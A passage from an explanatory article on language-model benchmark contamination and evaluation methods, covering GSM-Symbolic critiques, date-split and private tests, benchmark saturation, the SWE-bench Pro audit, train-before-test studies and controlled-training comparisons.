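| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain why scores dropped when questions used new names and numbers. They also concluded, much more broadly, that current language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

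In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov disputed the evidence from the first change. They tested each model separately and found no statistically significant difference between the original and new problems for 21 of the 25. Three models did significantly worse and one did better. The other drops could still be real, because a score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test could easily miss a drop of 5 or 6. When they compared seven of the larger models as a group, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

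The new problems may also have required harder arithmetic. One original problem has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls, but its template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the bouncy balls from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. They used this to estimate that the model would get all of that problem's arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference would account for most of the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole benchmark, though one template may not represent the other 99.

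Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main experiment on 20 of the models with a better-suited statistical method, which gives each template its own difficulty and so compares each original problem with its own variants. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. The variants did contain larger numbers overall, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the researchers found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from the training data. So the drop is probably real for some small models, but it doesn't occur in language models generally, and contamination is only one of its causes.

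Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but say that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. Neither side disputes the size of the drops on GSM-NoOp, which were significant for every model.

### What later models score

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the irrelevant-remark test in March with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original test set, GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 problems. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. But many of the remarks could reasonably have changed the answer, such as one that gave last month's price for an item. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the remarks to be irrelevant. On the problems with those remarks, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable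 from zero.

GPT-4o was the same version that had lost about 32 points in the original study, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Ambiguous remarks probably caused much of the original drop too, although the kiwi problem is hardly ambiguous. A language model chose which remarks to keep, so the filter may favour remarks that language models find easy to ignore. When a second model judged the remarks, it kept 36% instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

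Other tests from 2026 also suggest that the original conclusion no longer describes the best models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 GSM8K problems in several ways. When irrelevant context was added, performance collapsed only in GPT-4o-mini. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording.

How the problems are changed can still determine which system looks robust. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, a difficult US school competition, including one that laid out the text vertically in a snaking path. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. The mathematics was the same, so these drops may reflect how well a model reads scrambled text, and they are poor evidence that Claude had memorised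 more of the original problems.

Generated variants can also all be solved by the same method. A system that has learned to solve one version of the toy problem can solve the other 49, much as Olmo 3 improved on murder mysteries after training on rewritten versions. Apple published the GSM-Symbolic templates, so a developer could use them to generate as many practice problems as it wanted. A template test can show that a system relies on the exact wording or numbers of a problem, but a good score doesn't show that the system could solve a new kind of problem.

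### Sorting questions by date

Contests regularly publish new questions with known publication dates. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 programming problems published between May 2023 and May 2024 on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces. To compare two models, the tester uses only problems published after both models' training cutoffs, the dates on which their training data ends. If a developer doesn't publish a cutoff, the tester uses the model's release date instead.

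Publication dates can also reveal contamination. A DeepSeek model's accuracy fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, while GPT-4o's fell on those published from November 2023, its stated cutoff. If the problems had suddenly become harder, both models should have been affected at the same time. The drops instead came in different months, each close to the model's own cutoff or release, so contamination is a more plausible cause.

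Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, do the same with mathematics competitions, testing models soon after each competition. They found strong signs that leading models had trained on AIME 2024. They also tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. Their leaderboard marks results from models released after a competition, because those models might have trained on its problems. This warning applies to the three models with the best averages on the four main final-answer competitions, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4, which all came out after the last of those competitions in May 2025.

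New competitions have few problems. AIME has 30 a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Balunovic and colleagues run each model four times and treat the 120 answers as independent when they calculate a score's uncertainty, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points for a model that scores 90%. This accounts for random variation in the model's answers, but not for variation in which 30 problems the organisers chose. Counting each problem once would give a standard error of about 5.5 points.

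A date split tests a system only on questions published after its training cutoff. This keeps those exact questions out of the training data, provided that the stated cutoff is correct and covers every stage of training. The data may still include older problems with the same key idea. Testers also need newer questions for each new generation of systems.

### When the questions get harder

Suppose two equally able systems, neither of them contaminated, solve 60% of a contest's problems until the end of August. The organisers then make the problems harder, and both systems solve 50% for the rest of the year. One system's training data ends in August, so its score drops by 10 points at its cutoff. The other's ends in April. If the number of problems per month is constant, it solves 60% before its cutoff and 55% after, a drop of 5 points. The first system would wrongly appear more contaminated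 and worse on unseen problems (50% against 55%).

The tester can correct for a change in difficulty by comparing one system's drop in score with another's on the same tests. For example, if system C's training data ends in December and system D's ends in the previous June, only C could have trained on problems published between July and December. Neither could have trained on problems published from the following January to June.

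| System | July to December | January to June | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| D | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

D's drop estimates how much harder the problems became. The difference of differences is

(70 − 52) − (60 − 50) = 8 points

If harder problems alone would have lowered C's score as much as D's, they don't explain this part of C's drop. C's lead also shrinks from 10 points on the older problems to 2 on the newer ones, which give the fairer comparison.

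The assumption of equal drops is doubtful when the systems differ in ability. A fall from 90% to 80% is the same number of points as a fall from 60% to 50%, but it is exactly twice as large on the logit scale. The 8-point estimate is also subject to chance. With 100 problems in each period, its standard error is almost 10 points if the four scores vary independently. With 1,000 problems, it is about 3. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both systems answer the same problems.

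*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compares models' scores on old and new science questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the exams from 2019 to 2024, while open models scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher. GPT-5's change was therefore 5.5 to 7.2 points worse than the open models' changes. That could reflect some training on the older exams, but the 2025 exam has only 190 questions, so a single score has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The open models also scored about 30 points lower than GPT-5, so their results may not show how much harder the exam had become for GPT-5.

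A model's score can also drop sharply on new problems because it doesn't finish its reasoning. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a model that solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which appeared after its training cutoff. It finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems and on 11 of the 30 newer ones, and it got all 11 right. The drop therefore came from unfinished reasoning, which the paper attributes to harder or less familiar problems. This doesn't rule out contamination, since the model may also finish more easily on problems it has trained on.

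### Private tests and who has seen them

A private test keeps its questions off the web, but someone owns them and someone has to run the systems on them. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies' servers. They believed companies typically don't train on such data, but held back some extra problems in case the questions leaked. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025.

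FrontierMath, a private set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, led to a dispute over who had access. OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but this became widely known only in January 2025, weeks after the company announced a high score for its o3 model. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and that a separate hold-out set would allow independent checks.

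Balunovic and colleagues criticise this selective access because it disadvantages competitors and outsiders can't verify the results. A developer could keep its promise not to train on a test and still use it to choose between versions of a model or adjust settings, which they also count as contamination. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this with FrontierMath. But a score from a company that can study the questions supports a weaker claim than the same score from one that can't.

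Repeated submissions to a hidden test can inflate a developer's best score even if the developer never sees a question. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a hidden 100-question test, and each version would solve 60% of such questions in the long run. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. Real versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the gain smaller. The test's owner can limit the gain further by restricting submissions, or by keeping a final set for a single use, as with the hidden sets of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

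Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. For example, some remarks in GSM-NoOp are ambiguous, but nobody outside Apple can count them. Holding out test data also means isolating agents from the network, since they may otherwise find answers during the test.

### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined which features of a benchmark go with saturation, the point at which it no longer separates the best systems. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its estimated standard error. If R is this ratio, then

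saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation. It was at least 0.7, which the paper calls high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate chance variation. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the top and fifth models score 90% and 86% on 1,000 questions, the index is 0.79, a high value. With the usual standard error it would be 0.0005. When they recalculated the index for all the benchmarks with the usual standard error, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

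Among 60 benchmarks, those written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but hiding the test data made no measurable difference. However, only four of the benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, we would expect one of the four to be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Experts may also write harder questions, which take longer to saturate whether or not they leak.

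Even a larger sample would provide little evidence about contamination, because saturation is a separate problem. A completely secret arithmetic test will still saturate if every leading system can do grade-school arithmetic. If only one of five systems has trained on a test, its inflated score may widen the gap at the top and make the test look less saturated. The study suggests that secrecy alone won't keep a benchmark useful for long, but it gives no evidence that secrecy fails to prevent leaks.

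### The replacement for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a cleaner replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro are longer and more realistic, and they come from both public and private code projects. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of the leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

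An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4% of all tasks) to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number may be higher.

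Some faults lower scores and others raise them. As in SWE-bench Verified, many tests rejected correct solutions because they required unstated details. Some task descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers judged this lack of checking to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents judged it to be so in 4.1%.

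A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents counted only 531 tasks as sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests could account for about 30 of those. The model must also have passed at least 26 tasks whose main fault was a misleading description, missing information or an overly strict test, or about 36 by the engineers' count. It may have passed these because it guessed the unstated details, because the faults blocked only some correct solutions, or because it had trained on the original fixes, which are public.

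OpenAI gives no estimate of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, so we can't tell from the audit how much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% came from better programming. The audit does show that broken tasks could account for the entire difference between two systems that score a few points apart on this benchmark. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting them from the history of existing projects.

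## Does giving every system the same preparation make the comparison fair?

Evaluators can keep a test's questions secret, but they can rarely hide what kind of test it is. A developer who expects multiple-choice science questions can train a model on thousands of others like them, and a search for leaked test questions won't detect this. Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to prevent such practice and instead give every model the same practice before the test, a method called train-before-test. This removes much of the difference between models' scores, perhaps including some that reflects real achievement.

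### Practising for the kind of test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the tests during training. For example, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added instruction data (requests paired with good responses) to pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like questions and answers. More subtly, Google and Meta tried different mixtures of pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3 and used benchmark results to choose between them.

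Contamination exposes a model to particular test items, while training on the test task teaches it the format and skills that all the items share. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes the same distinction but treats both as cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. People want models that answer questions, and pretraining only teaches a model to continue text, so developers have good reason to train for the task as well. But some do more of this training than others, which makes it harder to compare their models fairly.

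*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a model whose training included, in one stage, the training sets of several benchmarks, among them GSM8K. On every benchmark except GSM8K, the model scores lower than a rival trained on 25 times as much text. The GSM8K result may reflect practice on similar problems or a real strength in maths, and the paper describes the comparison as contextual, not controlled.

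Developers can gain a lot this way without any leaked questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents BETR, a method that selects pretraining text by its resemblance to benchmark questions. The researchers ranked 10 million web documents by their similarity to each question in a set of benchmarks, and based each document's score on its best rank for any question. They then trained a fast classifier to predict which documents would score highly, ran it on the whole web collection, and kept the top 10% of the text.

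Models trained on this selection matched the best existing selection methods with 35% to 55% of the compute. Choosing text that resembled the benchmarks' training questions worked about as well as choosing text that resembled the test questions themselves (62.3% against 62.4% on average). Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average by only 0.2 points. The gain therefore came from training on text similar in kind to the benchmark questions.

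The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline is an existing filter for high-quality text.

| How the researchers chose the text | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, aimed at the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8% | 46.3% |

The first model leads DCLM-Baseline by 1.7 points on the ten benchmarks it was aimed at, but trails it by 2.1 points on the other 39. Someone who looked only at the ten standard benchmarks would pick the model that does worst on the other 39.

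### Fifty-six models before and after practice

Most developers don't disclose their training data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could not measure how much each model had trained on the test task. Because technical reports began to mention such training in late 2023, they instead compared base models trained before November of that year with those trained after it. They tested 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU.

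Newer models also tend to have more compute behind them, which the comparison has to take into account. The team estimated each model's pretraining compute C as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + error

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the level of compute (on the log scale) below which models do no better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises with compute beyond that level. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

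The team then trained all 56 models on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and some rose from chance accuracy to well above it. Afterwards, θ was within half a point of zero on both benchmarks. Accuracy still rose steadily with compute, so the practice had not made all the models equally accurate.

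These results held when the team moved the dividing date two months earlier or later. They also held on MMLU when only the newer models got the best of five learning rates (the size of the steps in training). Another 36 models, already tuned for chat or instructions, showed a similar pattern, though a gap of 2.7 points remained on GSM8K.

A gap near zero does not rule out a real difference. In a more detailed analysis, the team estimated how much of the newer models' lead did not come from training on the test task. For GSM8K the estimate was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of 5 or 6 points. The MMLU estimate was more precise, at −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9.

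Practice also changed how particular models compared. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at the same compute, and every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing on MMLU. Afterwards, the three families followed nearly the same trend. Pythia's developers had trained it on a curated collection that probably contained few exam-style questions, while Qwen 1.5's pretraining included instruction data. Across all 56 models, MMLU rank changed by 4.8 places on average and by 16 at most.

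Practice also let smaller models beat guessing on MMLU. Without it, older models needed about 10²² FLOPs of pretraining to do so, and researchers often describe this kind of threshold as the sudden emergence of an ability. After 64,000 practice questions, the threshold was about 6 × 10²⁰. Direct evaluation, which tests models as they are, can't distinguish between two models that are both guessing, even if one would learn the task much better than the other.

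### Was it really practice?

In the first of two experiments to check their explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took only older models and gave some copies a round of practice. The practised copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, close to the leads that newer models had. The team then gave both groups the same further practice, and the practised copies' leads shrank to 0.6 points.

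This shows that practice alone can create a gap of the observed size and that equal practice can remove it. It also supports the method's assumption that the benefit of practice levels off, since otherwise the copies that had practised twice would have stayed ahead. But the experiment can't show that newer models gained their lead in this way. As indirect evidence, the team trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by compute and accuracy. On GSM8K, it was right 73.9% of the time before the older models practised and 52.5% of the time afterwards, when guessing would give 50%.

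To test whether newer models had memorised the questions, the second experiment presented the same questions from ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense) in two formats. Each question has four possible answers. In the cloze format, which testers usually use for these benchmarks, the model receives only the question, and the tester checks which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation. In MMLU's format, the model also receives all the options, labelled with letters, and has to choose a letter.

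| Benchmark | Gap in cloze form | Gap as multiple choice | Gap as multiple choice, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. The newer models had an advantage only when they had to pick a letter, which some small models do badly because they tend to choose "A" whatever the question. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in cloze form too. Putting MMLU's questions in cloze form also reduced the newer models' lead, from 6.8 points to 0.8. Much of their apparent advantage in knowledge on MMLU was therefore skill with lettered options.

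GSM8K has no answer options to remove, so this experiment doesn't rule out memorisation there. The GSM1k study found that some models scored up to 8 points lower on newly written problems, so an average lead of 19 points is hard to explain by leaked questions alone.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. In 2024 the company Hugging Face switched its popular leaderboard of open models to harder tests, partly because of contamination. It considered two of them, GPQA and MuSR, unlikely to be contaminated. For the same compute, newer models still scored 1.4 points higher than older ones on GPQA and 1.5 points higher on MuSR, but both leads disappeared after the multiple-choice practice.

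Giving every system the same preparation evidently makes the comparison fair only to the extent that the preparation matches the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, practice reduced the lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4, probably because MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and the practice questions mostly had four. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant.

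### Rankings that agree

If unequal practice distorts scores differently on each benchmark, equal practice should make model rankings consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, using up to 50,000 examples, before testing it on that benchmark. Because there were 1,464 model-benchmark combinations to tune, they saved memory by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

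To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau. It considers every possible pair of models and counts how often two benchmarks put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over all benchmark pairs, it was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked on average 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before tuning and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

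Even the two maths benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K, disagreed before tuning, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 afterwards. The biggest outlier was Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute than tuning, raised the overall average only to 0.61.

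Tuning also brought rankings by benchmark score closer to rankings by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In theory a model that predicts text better should be better at most tasks, but before tuning the two rankings agreed only loosely. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on text from 2025, which none of the models could have trained on. Its average agreement with the benchmarks rose from 0.48 to 0.74 when they tuned the models on both kinds of material. For base models, perplexity before any tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after tuning, with a τ of 0.78. This suggests that tuning brought out something already in the models, because an artefact of tuning could hardly affect a measurement made beforehand.

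Zhang and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find the single underlying quantity that accounts for the most variation in the scores. This quantity accounted for 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after tuning. Within the Qwen family it accounted for 93%. So after equal preparation, a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest.

That common factor rises with pretraining compute, so it may mostly reflect bigger models scoring higher across the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing only models of similar size.

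| Parameters | Average τ, direct evaluation | Average τ, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Agreement improved in every group but stayed low among the larger models. With a τ of 0.28, two benchmarks still disagree about 36% of the pairs. Model families show the same thing. The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, went from 0.25 to 0.88. The Yi models all used similar amounts of compute and went only from 0.25 to 0.30. Someone choosing between several models of 7 billion parameters, which is a common situation, would get limited help from the method. (Some groups are small, and similar models are hard to put in order, so these figures are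 less certain than the overall average.)

The choice of benchmarks may also have helped a little. Zhang and colleagues excluded five benchmarks because more than 20% of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve with tuning. This rule makes sense for studying the effect of preparation, but it leaves out tests on which preparation worked badly.

### Preparation with one labelled answer

Train-before-test requires training data, but many newer benchmarks come without a training set, so evaluators have to substitute another dataset. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tuned a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by over 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. A ranking based on such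 preparation could therefore change with the choice of dataset.

Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs hardly any practice material. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then practises on the test questions without their answers. It answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer earns the reward. If 20 of the 32 attempts end in "12", training makes "12" more likely, whether or not it is correct.

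A model can improve this way without learning any new facts. If it gets a question right in 60% of attempts, its most common answer is right, and training pushes it towards giving that answer every time. If it usually gets a question wrong, training can make it worse. The final score should therefore depend largely on the number of questions for which the model's most common answer was right before training.

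The single example is essential for unfamiliar tasks. On hospital cases where the model has to name the disease, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. With both stages, models often did much better than when tested directly. Google's MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models reached about the level of human doctors. These cases gave the model all the clinical information at once, whereas a doctor usually has to decide which tests to order.

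Training on the test questions could count as contamination even without the answers, so Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The models did almost equally well on each half, so they had not improved only on the questions they trained on. They may still have improved only on questions of that kind, as Olmo 3 did after training on semantic duplicates of murder mysteries.

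Many research groups have built reasoning models by tuning the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on maths. These variants' published scores were on average 27 points above the base model's. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same preparation, that lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the variants. Direct testing can greatly understate what a model can do. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500, against 50.0% for its tuned variant. After preparation, the two scored 40.5% and 46.3%. One worked example and a set of questions without answers can't have taught the untuned model that much mathematics, so it must have been able to do most of it already.

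The "before" scores behind the 27-point figure come from different research groups, which may have used different prompts and settings, while Wang and Heckel produced all the "after" scores themselves. Some of the lead may have disappeared just because one team measured every model in the same way.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were the one kind of variant that stayed ahead of the base models after equal preparation. They had learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can add reasoning ability that practice with the task doesn't. The result also gives some reassurance about the method, since equal preparation evidently doesn't erase every difference between models.

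### What equal preparation takes away

Whether the newer models' lost leads were illusions depends on what counts as ability. The case that they were is fairly good on MMLU, where the cloze results suggest that newer models were mainly better at picking answer letters, a skill few people care about for its own sake. The case is weaker on GSM8K, because the practice material was 600,000 maths problems, and a model that has studied them has learned some maths as well as the test format. If newer models had already learned the same things in pretraining, their 19-point lead was a real difference in mathematical skill, even though other models could catch up with some tuning.

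The reasoning variants raise the same difficulty. Wang and Heckel cite an argument by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. But greater consistency is a real improvement for someone who asks a question once and needs the first answer to be right. The second stage of Wang and Heckel's method gives the base model much the same benefit that its tuned variants had already received, so it makes sense that the gap closes. That result is better evidence of how easy the improvement was to obtain than of whether it was worth having.

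In the invented comparison, equal preparation put A slightly ahead of B. It gave B's developer no credit for having chosen good textbooks.

Equal preparation also changes what kind of generalisation the test measures. A model that has just trained on thousands of examples from a benchmark's training set is being tested in-distribution. Its score measures how well it learns from examples of a known task, and is weak evidence of how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Testers can limit this problem by using practice material from a different source. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this for ARC and HellaSwag by having the models practise on other questions with lettered options. This comes closer to testing generalisation, because every model knew the format but much of the content might still be new.

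Equal preparation also doesn't remove contamination. A model that has memorised some of the test answers can still reproduce them after every model gets the same practice questions.

Giving every model "the same training" still takes some judgement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their standard settings made several models worse, including Llama 3 8B and the Qwen 2 models, so they used a lower learning rate for those. Most of the affected models were newer, so identical settings would have put newer models at a disadvantage and might have led the team to conclude that they were worse than older ones.

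### Which systems can testers prepare?

All this evidence comes from models with public weights. The largest model had 70 billion parameters in the 2025 study, 14 billion in Zhang and colleagues' study, and 7 billion in Wang and Heckel's comparison of reasoning variants. Most of these models also predate systems that reason at length before answering. A frontier system may already have had so much practice with every common type of test that further tuning would change little, but these studies can't confirm that.

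Outsiders often can't prepare commercial systems in the same way. Some companies don't let customers tune their models, and others may limit the tuning method or keep its details private, in which case equal practice material would not mean equal training. Zhang and colleagues reply that the problem lies with the providers, and hope that train-before-test will give companies another reason to make tuning easier. Until then, the method can't settle the comparisons between commercial systems that attract the most attention.

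The extra computing is a smaller obstacle. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to tune their 56 models, and about 400 to test them. For one small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel found that ordinary tuning took about 32 times as long as a direct test, while their own method took 6.6 times as long. Their method doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where two correct programs can look different, so a majority vote means little. Zhang and colleagues argue that testers could save money by using fewer benchmarks, since each predicts the others better after tuning. That works best for models of very different sizes, where the benchmarks agree most.

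### Potential and readiness

Zhang and colleagues say train-before-test measures a model's potential, meaning what it could achieve after adaptation, while direct evaluation measures whether it is ready to use. They don't present the first as a replacement for the second. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang recommends direct leaderboards to people who want a model that works immediately and train-before-test rankings to people who plan to tune one on their own data. Developers can also use potential to decide which version of a half-trained model to continue with.

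Zhang and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a buyer should simply pick the model with the best direct score on a benchmark close to the intended use. Benchmarks of the same skill often rank models differently under direct evaluation, no benchmark matches a real application exactly, and many organisations adapt a model before they use it. The last reason doesn't apply to someone who will use a commercial system as shipped.

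The objection that equal preparation erases achievements fails because the comparison is meant to measure potential, which doesn't include them. But this also limits what a ranking after preparation can prove. If one model comes out ahead, we know that it does better after that practice, but not whether the reason is its design, its data or extra compute.

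## How should differences in training data and compute be taken into account?

The surest way to find out whether a model's lead comes from its design, data or compute is to train new models that differ in only one of the three. Researchers can do this only for learning procedures they can rerun, which excludes most commercial systems. For those systems, outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence: trends across model sizes, estimates of compute, and measurements of how well each model predicts text it has never trained on.

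### Fixing the text, the compute or both

In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), the computational linguist Tal Linzen argued that systems should be pretrained on the same moderately sized corpus, so that a higher score would be evidence of a better design. The language leaderboards of the time let entrants pretrain on as much text as they liked. Linzen objected that this favoured whichever design could absorb the most text, while people learn a language from several orders of magnitude less.

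BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers chose the larger figure because children encounter fewer words than that by the age of 13. In the first year, models based on the LTG-BERT design won, and they outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests. The 2024 winner combined two training methods, predicting the next word and filling in blanks. The organisers also found that entries that used more training compute, measured in FLOPs, tended to score higher. The word limit did not limit compute, because a team with more hardware could train on the same words many more times. For 2025 the organisers capped the number of passes through the text at ten.

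DataComp-LM, a 2024 contest, fixes the model design, training recipe and compute, and lets only the data vary. Entrants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens collected from the web, and the resulting models are scored on 53 tests. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on DCLM-Baseline, the organisers' own selection, scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points above the previous best model with public training data, while using 40% less compute. BETR later beat DCLM-Baseline on the ten benchmarks it was aimed at but lost to it on 39 others, so even in a tightly controlled contest, the ranking of datasets depends on the tests used.

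### Training that stops at a date

Researchers can also limit what a model could know by training it only on text from before a given date, then test it on anything that happened afterwards. The Ranke-4B models, from a team that includes researchers at the University of Zurich, were trained on historical text ending in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. The 1913 cutoff gives testers more than a century of events and discoveries to use, compared with the few months of new questions they get from contest problems sorted by date.

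Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed an ambitious version of this test, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. A developer would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If the dates are right, the finished theory can't be in the training data.

Dating the training text correctly is difficult. A digitised book from 1905 may include a modern preface, and a single misdated physics textbook could invalidate the experiment. The testers also know the answer and could steer the system towards it through their prompts. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, so the system would start with part of the answer.

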